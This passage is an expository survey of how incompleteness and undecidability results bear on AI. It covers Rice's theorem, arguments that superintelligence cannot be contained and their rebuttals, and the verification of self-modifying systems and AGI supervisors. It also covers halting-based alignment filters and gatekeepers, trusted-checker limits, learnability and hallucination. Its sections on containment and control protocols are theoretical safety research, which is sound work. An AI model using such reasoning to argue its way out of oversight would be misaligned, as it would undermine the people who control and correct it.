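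Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, starts from a consistent theory instead. In his system DTK, truth and absolute provability (provability by the idealized mind) can both apply to sentences that are themselves about truth and absolute provability. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument is invalid in it. Koellner shows that DTK neither proves nor refutes either of the disjunction's two claims, that the mind surpasses every machine and that there are absolutely undecidable sentences. These results still hold when he strengthens the principles about absolute provability, and he gives reasons to think that no plausible change in the theory of truth would help settle either claim.

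No one can survey every possible theory of truth, however, and Stern did find one in which it can be proved that no machine is equivalent to the mind. In this theory, neither a liar sentence L nor its negation is true, and "L or not L" is not true either. Every system with classical logic proves "L or not L", so no such system proves only truths, and a mind that proves only truths cannot be equivalent to any of them. The proof is valid, but Stern does not find it convincing because it requires counting every classical formal system, including PA, as unsound. A mechanist has far more reason to reject that theory of truth than to give up mechanism.

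Penrose wanted the Gödelian argument to support a theory of consciousness. He concluded that the physics of the brain must include processes that no computer can simulate, and he looked for them in quantum effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Chalmers thinks that without the Gödelian argument there is little reason to believe this. He adds that it is no easier to see why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to conscious experience than why computation should.

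## Limits on judging what programs will do

Lucas and Penrose wanted to show that machines cannot match people. Other writers have used similar reasoning to argue that no one can predict what a machine will do, and in particular whether an advanced AI is safe to run. Most of these arguments rest on a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It extends Turing's result about the halting problem to almost every question about what a program does.

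### Rice's theorem

Given an input, a program either returns an output or runs forever. Call a property of programs *behavioural* if it depends only on what the program returns, if anything, for each input. "Returns the square of every number" is behavioural. "Is under 100 lines long" is not, because a short program and a long one can return the same outputs. A property is *trivial* if every program has it or no program does. Rice's theorem is then:

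*For any non-trivial behavioural property, no program correctly decides, for every program, whether it has the property.*

For the proof, suppose that a program D does decide such a property. Assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead, which D decides equally well.) Some program b has the property, since it is non-trivial. To find out whether a program a halts on an input i, write a new program t that does the following on any input n:

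1. Run a on i and ignore the result.
2. Run b on n and return its output.

If a halts on i, t reaches step 2 and returns what b returns, so t has the property. If a runs forever on i, t never returns anything, so it lacks the property. D's output for t would therefore tell us whether a halts on i, so D would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The theorem is about deciding every case correctly, with a yes or a no, and it covers only properties that depend on outputs alone. "Halts within 1,000 steps on input 0" is not behavioural in this sense, since a slower program may return the same outputs. Anyone can decide it by running the program on input 0 for 1,000 steps.

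### Deciding whether a program is harmful

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this construction to harm. Suppose a program Harm(R, D) decides whether running program R on input D will harm humans. For any program T and input I, we can write a program that runs T on I and then harms humans. This program harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so Harm could be used to solve the halting problem.

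To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one harmful action is open to it. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They conclude that no algorithm can do this in every case. The requirement to allow other actions is essential, because Rice's theorem does not rule out blocking every action, which would prevent all harm by the machine but make it useless.

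The result received a lot of press attention, some of which presented it as a proof that safe AI is impossible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to judge only the programs they build, not arbitrary ones. No procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Yampolskiy considers powerful AI uncontainable, but even he remarks in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

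Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they assume that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER replies that people could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Even if every superintelligence could run any program, that would not answer the objection. Their proof treats running an arbitrary program T as harmless, because T is isolated from the outside world. By the same reasoning, a system that runs any program it receives is harmless if the results never affect anything outside it. Whether a system does harm depends on how its computations lead to actions.

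For the same reason, the ability to run any program does not make a system unpredictable. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, infer from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But a person with pencil and paper can also run any program, as CSER points out, and we can still predict much of what people do.

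Alfonseca and colleagues also claim, without proof, that restricting the class of programs cannot help, since a machine must be fully general to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. In a 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they conceded that we run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubted that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. This worry is reasonable, and CSER agrees that complex programs can have consequences nobody foresees, but it is about complexity and would remain even if Rice's theorem were false.

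### Self-modifying systems

Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026) is more ambitious and covers both fixed systems and systems that rewrite themselves.

For fixed systems, Gumbau Mezquita relies on the theorems of Rice and Gödel, and then answers the objection that real computers are finite. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the sentences of first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists") that are true in every finite structure. So no general method can certify arbitrary safety requirements across all possible finite hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search can decide the matter for any one configuration, although the search may be hopelessly long. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions.

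The main new theorem is about self-modification. Let Φ be a program that takes the code of any system x and returns the code of its next version, Φ(x). Let safety be some behavioural property. The theorem is that no program decides, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status, both safe or both unsafe. There are three assumptions:

- If two programs return the same outputs, their next versions also return the same outputs.
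- A program that never returns anything is unsafe, and so is its next version.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

The first assumption implies that "has the same safety status as its next version" is a behavioural property. The other two imply that some programs have this property and some do not, so Rice's theorem applies.

The proof needs only one program whose status changes and one whose status does not, so it does not depend on the odd choice to count a program that does nothing as unsafe. The first assumption, however, does restrict the result. Gumbau Mezquita describes self-improvement as a system inspecting and modifying its own source code. Such a system could easily treat two programs differently because of how they are written, even when their outputs agree.

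The paper draws two further conclusions, and neither follows. One is that no algorithm, given a system *known* to be safe, can decide whether its next version will be safe. The paper's own example of a suitable Φ is a counterexample. In that example, a program is "safe" if it halts on every input, and its next version behaves the same on input 0 but runs forever on all other inputs. The next version of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm given a program known to be safe can correctly answer "unsafe" every time. The theorem holds in this case only because it is hard to tell whether the original program is safe.

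The conclusion is true for some other modifications. Suppose the next version, whatever its input, searches through the old program's outputs for a 0 and stops when it finds one. Even if we know the old program always halts, no general method can determine whether it ever returns 0.

The other conclusion, that only a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, has a counterexample. Again let "safe" mean halting on every input, and let Φ produce a next version that first computes what the old program returns for input 0. If this is 0, the next version runs forever. Otherwise, it runs the old program on its own input and adds one to the result. This Φ satisfies all three assumptions, since a program that always returns 0 is safe and has an unsafe next version. But if the first program returns 1 for every input, its successors return 2, then 3,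 then 4, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, and a short proof by induction shows that every version is safe.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that testing cannot establish safety. If a verifier checks finitely many inputs at each stage and approves the system whenever it handles those correctly, some evolving system will pass every test while misbehaving at every stage on an input outside that stage's test set. This is correct, and a good reason not to rely on tests alone. But the paper also claims that any verifier that finishes its work must look at only a finite part of the system's behaviour. A verifier that reads the program's code can prove facts about infinitely many inputs at once, as the induction just given does.

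The paper's argument against having one AGI supervise another does not hold in general either. The proof that the supervisor's own reliability is undecidable assumes that the supervisor also rewrites itself by a rule that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an adequate supervisor must be able to run any program, but this does not imply that it must rewrite itself.

### Building systems that are easier to judge

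Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and each one's construction proves that it has the property.

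Melo and colleagues assume a *judge*, a program that takes an input and the system's output and either approves or rejects the output. The system is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of arithmetical operations, so it always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, checking all 2ᴸ of them decides whether it is aligned. This is impractical for all but tiny inputs, so they suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and adding a filter that replaces any rejected output with a harmless default that the judge approves. The filtered system is aligned by construction, without anyone having to predict what the network will do.

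Loops can undo this guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, and nothing ensures that it ever will. Deployed models therefore have a fixed limit on the number of steps. An AI agent puts another loop around the model, and that loop needs its own limit, such as a counter for the whole system.

Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable too, but this needs an extra condition. Consider a program that, on input n, runs some program a for n steps, returns a forbidden word if a has halted by then, and returns "OK" otherwise. It always halts, but it returns the forbidden word for some n exactly when a halts. The exhaustive check works for a neural network because its inputs have a fixed length. A fixed limit on the number of steps would also be enough, because it limits how much of the input a program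 can read.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite, halting machines only moves the difficulty from single configurations to the class of all of them. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out only a method that works for every safety requirement. A particular requirement may still be provable for all the configurations a particular system could reach.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may still take too long to answer, and that the answer may be that the system is misaligned. They say the main practical difficulty with their filter is defining the judge, the program that recognises unacceptable outputs. For an agent acting in the world, writing that program may be most of the problem.

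### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

Another way around Rice's theorem is to let the checker abstain. For example, a checker could run a program for a million steps, then output "halts" if the program has stopped and "don't know" otherwise. This checker would never be wrong. A better checker could also search for proofs that the program halts or that it doesn't.

Alfonseca and colleagues concluded in 2021 that at best we must accept a small but positive error rate in deciding whether machines are harmful. But a gatekeeper that runs only programs it has proved harmless never runs a harmful one, though it also rejects some harmless programs.

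Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, asked whether a checker of this kind could at least do as well as people. They consider any AI system that either answers a question or abstains, and define three properties:

- *Accuracy*: the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain. If it uses randomness, every answer that it has a non-zero probability of giving must be correct.
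- *Trust*: a group of people trusts the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof, on tests or on something else, and it may be mistaken.
- *Human-level reasoning*: whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance of a task, the system has a non-zero probability of solving it.

Their theorem is that no system has all three. The basic argument is for a system A that always halts and does not use randomness. Let C be the following program, which can obtain its own code by the diagonal method:

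1. Run A on the code of C.
2. If A outputs "halts", run forever. Otherwise, stop.

If A output "halts", C would run forever and A would be wrong. So if A is accurate, it does not output "halts", and C halts. People who trust A can conclude from this that C halts, but A cannot output the same conclusion without making it false.

The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. Here the question is whether a program is *well-behaved*, meaning it halts on every input. The contrary program C now takes two inputs, a program P and a text T that is supposed to be a step-by-step record of a run of A on P.

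1. If T is not a correct record of a possible run of A on P that ends in "well-behaved", return 0.
2. Otherwise, run P on the pair (P, T) and return the word "Not" followed by P's output.

The first of Panigrahy and Sharan's two lemmas is that *if A is accurate, C is well-behaved*. C first checks a finite record, which takes finitely many steps. It then runs P only if A can declare P well-behaved, in which case P halts because A is accurate.

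The second lemma is that *A can never output "well-behaved" for C*. Suppose a record T shows A doing so. When C runs on the pair (C, T), the record passes the check, so C returns "Not" followed by whatever C returns on (C, T). This is a contradiction, because no finite text is identical to itself with "Not" in front.

Panigrahy and Sharan state the second lemma for any A, but the proof works only if A is accurate. If A wrongly classified C as well-behaved, C would call itself forever on (C, T) and never return an output, so there would be no contradiction. This does not affect the theorem, which covers only accurate systems.

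A similar program works for any property covered by Rice's theorem, provided that A always halts and that running A does not itself determine whether the program has the property. For harm, the program runs A on its own code, then does something harmful if A outputs "harmless" and something harmless otherwise. If A never labels a harmful program "harmless", it does not output "harmless" here, so the program is harmless. If A is used as a gatekeeper, its error is to reject a harmless program that someone designed to contradict it.

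### Time limits and calibration

Whether a program halts within T steps can be decided by running it for T steps. Panigrahy and Sharan show that people who trust A can still have a speed advantage on this question. Their program calls A to predict whether the program itself will halt within T steps. The program stops if A outputs "does not halt in time" and otherwise runs forever.

If A is accurate, the program does not halt within T steps, because it halts only after A outputs that it won't, and halting in time would make that output wrong. But if A gave this answer in fewer than T − c steps, where c is the small fixed number of steps the program needs for everything else, the program would halt in time. So A must either take about T steps or abstain. People who trust A can prove that the program does not halt within T steps, and their proof is equally short even if T is a trillion.

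Panigrahy and Sharan translate these results into more familiar AI tasks. A program's successive states can be the positions in a planning problem, with its halting state as the goal. If the program has a time limit, its states become points in a finite network, and the task is to decide whether a path leads from one point to another. If A is accurate, it needs time nearly proportional to the size of the network to answer a question whose answer has a short proof.

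They also relax accuracy to a rough form of *calibration*. If A outputs "halts" for a program with probability p greater than zero, the program must halt with a probability between p − 0.25 and p + 0.25. The same applies to "does not halt". A must itself always halt. The contrary program now runs A on its own code many times to find out whether p is above one half, using a statistical test with a 1% risk of error. If p appears to be above one half, it runs forever, and otherwise it stops. There are four cases:

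| Probability p that A outputs "halts" | Probability that the program halts | What calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | at most 0.01 | more than 0.25 |
| exactly 0.5 | at most 0.1, since the test itself may never finish | at least 0.25 |
| between 0 and 0.5 | at least 0.99 | less than 0.75 |
| 0 | at least 0.99 | nothing |

Only p = 0 is consistent with calibration, so A never outputs "halts" for this program, even though the program halts with probability at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains on it. That is slightly too strong, because their definition would also let A output "does not halt" about a quarter of the time.

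They caution that the results are about the worst case, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The three properties might well be compatible under looser definitions that are still useful. They add that they are not claiming human reasoning is superior to AI, since people make mistakes and have limited time.

Panigrahy and Sharan also discuss retraining A so that it can handle C. The improved system would have a contrary program of its own, so the theorem would still apply. But each particular failure is narrow. If A always halts because of a time limit, the same system with a longer limit can run the basic version of C and detect that it halts.

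### Whether a trusted human does any better

The proofs require only that a program can run A, whatever kind of system A is. They would also apply to a person if a program could simulate one.

Suppose that Alice is a mathematician who never makes a false claim about whether a program halts, that a program can simulate her, and that her colleague Bob trusts her to be accurate. Let C be a program that simulates Alice thinking about C, runs forever if she declares that C halts, and halts otherwise. Alice cannot declare that C halts without being wrong, but Bob can prove that it halts from his assumption that she is accurate. Bob is human, so by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition Alice does not reason at a human level. If Bob is accurate and Alice trusts him, the same argument applies to Bob. Lucas was in the same position with Whiteley's sentence, which he could not consistently assert although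 other people could.

If no program can simulate a person, the theorem does not apply to Alice directly, but a program could still message her to ask whether it will stop after it gets her reply, and then do the opposite of what she says. She is at a disadvantage because her answer affects what the program does, while Bob's does not. A second AI that assumes A is accurate could take Bob's place.

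Without assuming anything about A, Bob can prove only that *if A is accurate, C halts*. This is like the conditional Con(F) → G in Lucas's argument, and nothing prevents A from proving it too. To conclude that C halts, Bob needs the premise that A is accurate, but trust, as Panigrahy and Sharan define it, does not require him to have established this. If he is wrong about A's accuracy and A outputs "halts", C runs forever and his conclusion is false.

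Their theorem avoids that case by supposing that A is in fact accurate, which makes Bob's premise true and his conclusion correct. But people don't usually call a solution provably correct if it depends on an unproved premise. On a stricter reading, Bob would have to prove that A never gives a wrong answer, and nobody knows how to do that for something as complicated as a large neural network.

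## Limits on learning and prediction

The contrary programs in Panigrahy and Sharan's proofs defeat a checker by running it and doing the opposite of what it outputs. A similar trick works against any program that learns from data and must predict what comes next. Some writers have concluded that no simple learning algorithm can be truly general, or that language models will always make things up. Writers on these limits often cite Gödel's theorems, but only a few of the results involve them.

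### A sequence that defeats its predictor

Let a *predictor* be a program that takes any finite string of bits, always halts, and outputs a guess at the next bit. It *learns* an infinite sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. No predictor learns every computable sequence, meaning every sequence that some program can print. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess from the bits before it, starting with its guess from the empty string. A program can print this sequence by running the predictor and flipping each guess, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor gets every bit wrong.

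A majority-vote predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. Making each bit the opposite of its guess produces a sequence that it always gets wrong. It starts with a tie and guesses 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. The count is tied again, so the pattern repeats as 1, 0, 1, 0, .... A predictor that guesses the opposite of the last bit learns this sequence. If its first guess is 0, the same construction produces 1, 1, 1, ... against it, which majority vote learns.

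Guessing at random does not help the predictor much, because the contrary sequence can use whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor is then right at most about half the time.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, learns every computable sequence. It considers all the programs that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. But no program can carry this out, so no program can print the sequence that contradicts each of its predictions. Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument of this kind against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) generalises the argument to Solomonoff's approach and adds that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. The argument doesn't involve incompleteness, because it is about what programs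 output, not what a formal system proves.

### Legg's theorems

A weaker goal is a predictor that learns every *simple* sequence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. A predictor is *n-strong* if it learns every computable sequence of complexity up to n.

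Legg's first theorem is that an n-strong predictor must have a complexity of at least about n. The proof uses only a diagonal argument. A program can print a predictor's contrary sequence using just the predictor and a short routine that flips its guesses, so the sequence's complexity is at most c bits more than the predictor's, where c is a constant. An n-strong predictor does not learn its contrary sequence, so that sequence must have complexity above n, and the predictor's complexity must be above n − c.

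Some predictors are n-strong, and their complexity need be only slightly greater than n. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print infinite sequences. A predictor with h built into it can run all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough, then copy the output of the first one that matches the data. After enough data, only programs that print the right sequence still match.

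His second theorem is that for any consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic, there is a bound m such that for n above m, F does not prove of any particular predictor that it is n-strong. Legg estimates that m is in the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of F and programming language. The proof runs as follows:

1. Let s be a program that goes through all the proofs in F until it finds a proof that some predictor p is n-strong, and then outputs p.
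2. Apart from fixed code, s needs to contain only the number n, so its length grows no faster than the logarithm of n.
3. If s ever stops, it is a short description of p, so p has low complexity.
4. But an n-strong predictor has complexity above n − c. For large n this is a contradiction, so s never stops.

Step 4 assumes that what F proves about p is true. The weaker assumption that F is consistent is enough if F can prove Legg's first theorem, as PA can. F would then contradict itself by proving both that p's complexity is above n − c and, by checking the run of s, that it is not.

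This limit comes from incompleteness itself. The proof is modelled on Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's first theorem, in which a system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above a certain bound. As with Benacerraf's machine, the difficulty is in identifying the right program. We can write out one candidate predictor for each possible value of h and prove that one of them is n-strong, but for large n, F cannot prove which one it is.

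Legg concludes that extremely powerful prediction algorithms cannot be discovered mathematically, and that work on very general ones must become mainly experimental. He extends this conclusion to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

Being n-strong is a very demanding standard, so this need not discourage anyone hoping for a short learning algorithm with a proof that it is general. The sequences that require complex predictors are practically impossible to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can print within 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and copies the next bit from the first one whose output matches. The same result holds with any computable function in place of 2ⁿ, however fast it grows.

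A short algorithm can provably learn every sequence that anyone could generate in practice, but it would need about 2²⁰² steps to make a prediction after 100 bits. A useful theory would also have to limit the predictor's computing time and account for how quickly it learns, which Legg describes as a much harder problem. If the sequences and the predictor have about the same time limit, the diagonal argument applies again, because flipping a bit takes almost no time.

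### Learning and the size of the continuum

*Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš, Moran and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning problem whose solvability can be neither proved nor refuted in ZFC. The motivating example is the problem of showing an advertisement to the people most likely to visit a website, given only a sample of past visitors.

In the mathematical version, an unknown probability distribution picks points from some finite subset of the interval from 0 to 1. The learner sees m points, where m does not depend on the distribution, and outputs a finite set. With probability at least 2/3, this set must contain at least 2/3 of the distribution's probability. Outputting the sample itself is not enough, because the distribution might be uniform over a million points.

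If the points were whole numbers, three samples would be enough. The learner could output every number up to the largest sample. This fails only if more than a third of the probability lies above all three samples, and the chance of that is at most (2/3)³, or about 0.30.

The same method fails for the interval because there are infinitely many points below any point except 0, but other orderings are possible. Set theorists write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger infinite size, and so on. The *continuum hypothesis* is that the interval has size ℵ₁. If it is true, the axiom of choice provides an ordering in which only countably many points (no more than there are whole numbers) come before any given point. *Learnability*, a post on a logic mailing list, sketches how to use this. The learner takes the sampled point that comes last in the ordering, together with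 everything before it. This countable set probably has most of the probability. The learner then arranges the set like the whole numbers and repeats the procedure, which leaves a finite set. If the interval has size ℵ₂, the learner needs three rounds, and so on.

If the interval is larger than every ℵₖ, no learner exists. The 2017 preprint, *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, explains this with a game. Alice receives m + 1 points and sends Bob all but one of them. Bob must output a finite set that contains all m + 1. A learner that needs d samples gives them a way to win when m is at least 3d/2. Bob runs the learner on every sample of d points from those he received, and outputs everything it returns along with the points he received. If this failed no matter which point Alice left out, the learner's output on any sample of d of the m + 1 points would include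 none of the others. The learner would then fail on the uniform distribution over the m + 1 points, because its output would contain at most d of them, which is less than 2/3.

But if Alice and Bob can win the game on a large set, they can also win a harder game on any smaller infinite set. Suppose they can win with k + 1 points from a set X by sending at most k of them, and let Y be an infinite subset of X with smaller cardinality. Bob's possible outputs for up to k points of Y together contain at most as many points as Y, so some point x of X is in none of them. If Alice is given x and any k points of Y, she has to send x, because Bob cannot recover it otherwise, so she leaves out at least one point of Y. Since x is fixed, Bob can know it in advance, and they can win with k points from Y by sending at most k − 1. Repeating this with smaller and smaller infinite sets leads to a game where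 Alice has one point and sends nothing. Bob must then always output the same finite set, so he cannot win, because the point comes from an infinite set.

The problem is therefore solvable exactly when the interval has size ℵₖ for some finite k. If ZFC is consistent, it does not settle whether the interval has such a size. Gödel proved in 1940 that ZFC cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, and *forcing*, a method Paul Cohen introduced in 1963, yields models of ZFC in which the interval is larger than every ℵₖ.

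None of this requires the incompleteness theorems, although the University of Waterloo's announcement *Professor Shai Ben-David and colleagues' work on machine learning* (2019) linked the result to shortcomings of mathematics that Gödel discovered in the 1930s. In *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019), Hart complained of a similar confusion in the journal *Nature*.

Hart mainly objects that the learners are not algorithms. A "learner" here is any function from samples to finite sets, and the ones described above depend on orderings that nobody can specify. Hart shows that no Borel measurable function solves the problem, and that class covers practically any function one could define explicitly. He suggests that the paper should have been called "EMX-learning is impossible", where EMX is the paper's name for this kind of problem. If the points are rational numbers instead,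 the method for whole numbers still works. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that their case may not arise in practice.

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) gives a newer example, in which the learner sees only positive examples. It must output either a single point or a huge set A plus one of infinitely many extra points, and examples from A don't show which extra point is safe to include. Choosing one at random from a long list works, because any particular point is unlikely to be chosen. For some sets A, whether a deterministic learner can succeed is independent of ZFC. This problem does not arise for domains of size less than ℵ_ω, the first size above ℵₖ for every finite k, and so does not arise for countable domains.

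Some learnability questions remain independent of the axioms even when learners must be programs. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) discusses a construction by Matthias Caro that gives, for any sufficiently expressive formal system, a class of yes-or-no rules that is learnable from examples exactly when the system is consistent. A simple example for ZFC is the class of rules listed by a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. The program lists a single rule at first. If it finds a contradiction, it goes on to list every rule that answers "yes" for only finitely many inputs, which makes the class too rich to learn. If ZFC is consistent, then by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that the class is learnable. It also cannot prove that the class is unlearnable, unless it falsely proves its own inconsistency. Anyone who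 trusts ZFC can still conclude that the class is learnable.

### Must language models hallucinate?

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible falsehood. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a model as a program that always halts and the truth as a computable function f from questions to answers. It counts a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, the model's answer to some question differs from f's. The proof lists every training stage of every model under consideration and chooses f so that its answer to question i differs from the answer given by the ith stage on the list. Every one of these models therefore hallucinates. If f's answer to question i is instead chosen to differ from the answers of the first i stages, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

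This is the same construction as the contrary sequence, with questions in place of bits, and it has nothing to do with incompleteness. It shows that no model trained on examples alone can be right for every possible truth. It doesn't follow, as Xu and colleagues infer, that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because they choose f to contradict the models and no one chose the real world's facts for that purpose. They also accept that the theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about f from a database or other outside source.

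Wrong answers to infinitely many questions may hardly matter if people rarely ask those questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination negligible.

A model can also output "I don't know". Xu and colleagues grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but argue that the diagonal argument applies to any answer a model gives outside its training data. That again shows only that the answer would be false for some possible f. A model could abstain whenever its evidence is weak, but Panigrahy and Sharan's results on calibration show that it would then have to abstain on some questions that people can answer.

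*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) reports that Banerjee and colleagues argued in 2024, citing Gödel's theorem, that a language model cannot verify its answers because its training data are incomplete. But "incomplete" here means only that the data lack some facts, which is not what it means in Gödel's theorem.

Karpowicz treats a language model's components as bidders in an auction who compete to influence the answer. When they compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining their reports can at once be truthful, avoid unsupported confidence, keep every relevant component involved and give the best available answer. His theorems use neither incompleteness nor a diagonal argument, and he presents the comparison with Gödel only as an analogy. He notes that an overconfident answer may still be correct, so the theorems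 do not prove that models must give false answers.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation that is more informative about actual errors. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, even if the data contain no errors.

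Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this. They typically give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the main benchmarks score uncertainty, since adding a few separate tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

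## The cost of finding proofs

Legg's short predictor can learn any sequence that anyone could generate in practice, but it would take far too long to run. Proving a theorem can be impractical too. Some theorems of PA have no proof short enough to fit in the observable universe, and others have a ten-page proof that nobody can find among all the strings of that length. Gödel wrote about the length of proofs in a 1936 paper and about the work of finding them in a 1956 letter.

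### Theorems whose proofs are too long

No computable function of a theorem's length gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one did for PA, a program could decide whether PA proves any given sentence by calculating the limit and checking every string up to that length. But if PA is consistent, no program can decide this for every sentence, by the diagonal argument that Schwarz's textbook uses to prove incompleteness.

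The diagonal lemma gives an example of a theorem whose proofs are all too long to write out. For any number n, there is a sentence Gₙ that is equivalent in PA to "PA has no proof of Gₙ with n symbols or fewer". Let n be 10¹⁰⁰. If Gₙ had a proof that short, PA would also prove that the proof exists, and would therefore prove ¬Gₙ. So if PA is consistent, there is no such proof, and Gₙ is true. PA does prove Gₙ, because checking all the strings of up to n symbols is a finite calculation. But every proof has more than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

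The argument that Gₙ is true took a few lines. It assumes that PA is consistent, so PA with the extra axiom Con(PA) can carry it out and prove Gₙ in a manageable number of pages.

Gödel's *speed-up theorem* of 1936 generalises this. He compared arithmetic with a stronger system that also covers sets of numbers, then with one that adds sets of sets, and so on. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, infinitely many theorems of the weaker system have a proof of some length l in the stronger system but no proof of length f(l) or less in the weaker one. Gödel measured length in lines. He gave no proof of the theorem, and Samuel Buss published one in 1994.

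Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski (1971) gave a short argument that counts symbols instead of lines. Let T be a consistent system with enough arithmetic, and let A be any sentence that T does not prove. Suppose that adding A as an axiom shortens proofs by only a limited amount, meaning that for some computable, increasing function f, any theorem of T with an l-symbol proof in T + A has a proof in T with at most f(l) symbols.

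1. For any sentence C, T + A proves "A or C" in a few lines, since A is an axiom. We can calculate the length l of this proof from C.
2. So if T proves "A or C" at all, it has a proof with at most f(l) symbols, and a program can find out by checking every string up to that length.
3. T proves "A or C" exactly when T + ¬A proves C. The program can therefore decide what T + ¬A proves.
4. T + ¬A is consistent, because T does not prove A. No program can decide what such a system proves, so the supposition is false.

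This argument doesn't require A to be true. Adding the false axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA shortens some proofs as dramatically as adding Con(PA) does. Shorter proofs alone are therefore not a reason to believe an axiom, which matters if a superintelligence adopts stronger axioms to save work.

### Consistency up to a given length

By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system T with enough arithmetic does not prove Con(T). But for each n, T does prove the weaker statement Con(T, n), that no proof in T with n symbols or fewer ends in 0 = 1, since this can be verified by a finite check. In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that the proofs of Con(T, n) in T have length at least nᵋ for some fixed ε above zero. Pavel Pudlák published a proof of such a bound in 1986.

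The reason is a finite version of the second theorem. If T had a proof of Gₙ with n symbols or fewer, we could turn it into a contradiction in T with at most nᵏ symbols, where k is a constant. T can prove this too, so it proves Con(T, nᵏ) → Gₙ. That proof is short even for large n, because it contains n only as a numeral. A proof of Con(T, nᵏ) with far fewer than n symbols would therefore give a proof of Gₙ with at most n symbols, which is impossible if T is consistent. So proving consistency up to length nᵏ takes roughly n symbols or more.

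Checking every string one by one gives an exponentially long proof of Con(T, n). Pudlák's results give much shorter proofs, of polynomial length, for both PA and ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), as Grobner (2026) explains in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. These proofs use a limited definition of truth. By Tarski's theorem, T cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences of up to n symbols. T can then prove that the axioms of that size are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, so no proof of that size ends in 0 = 1.

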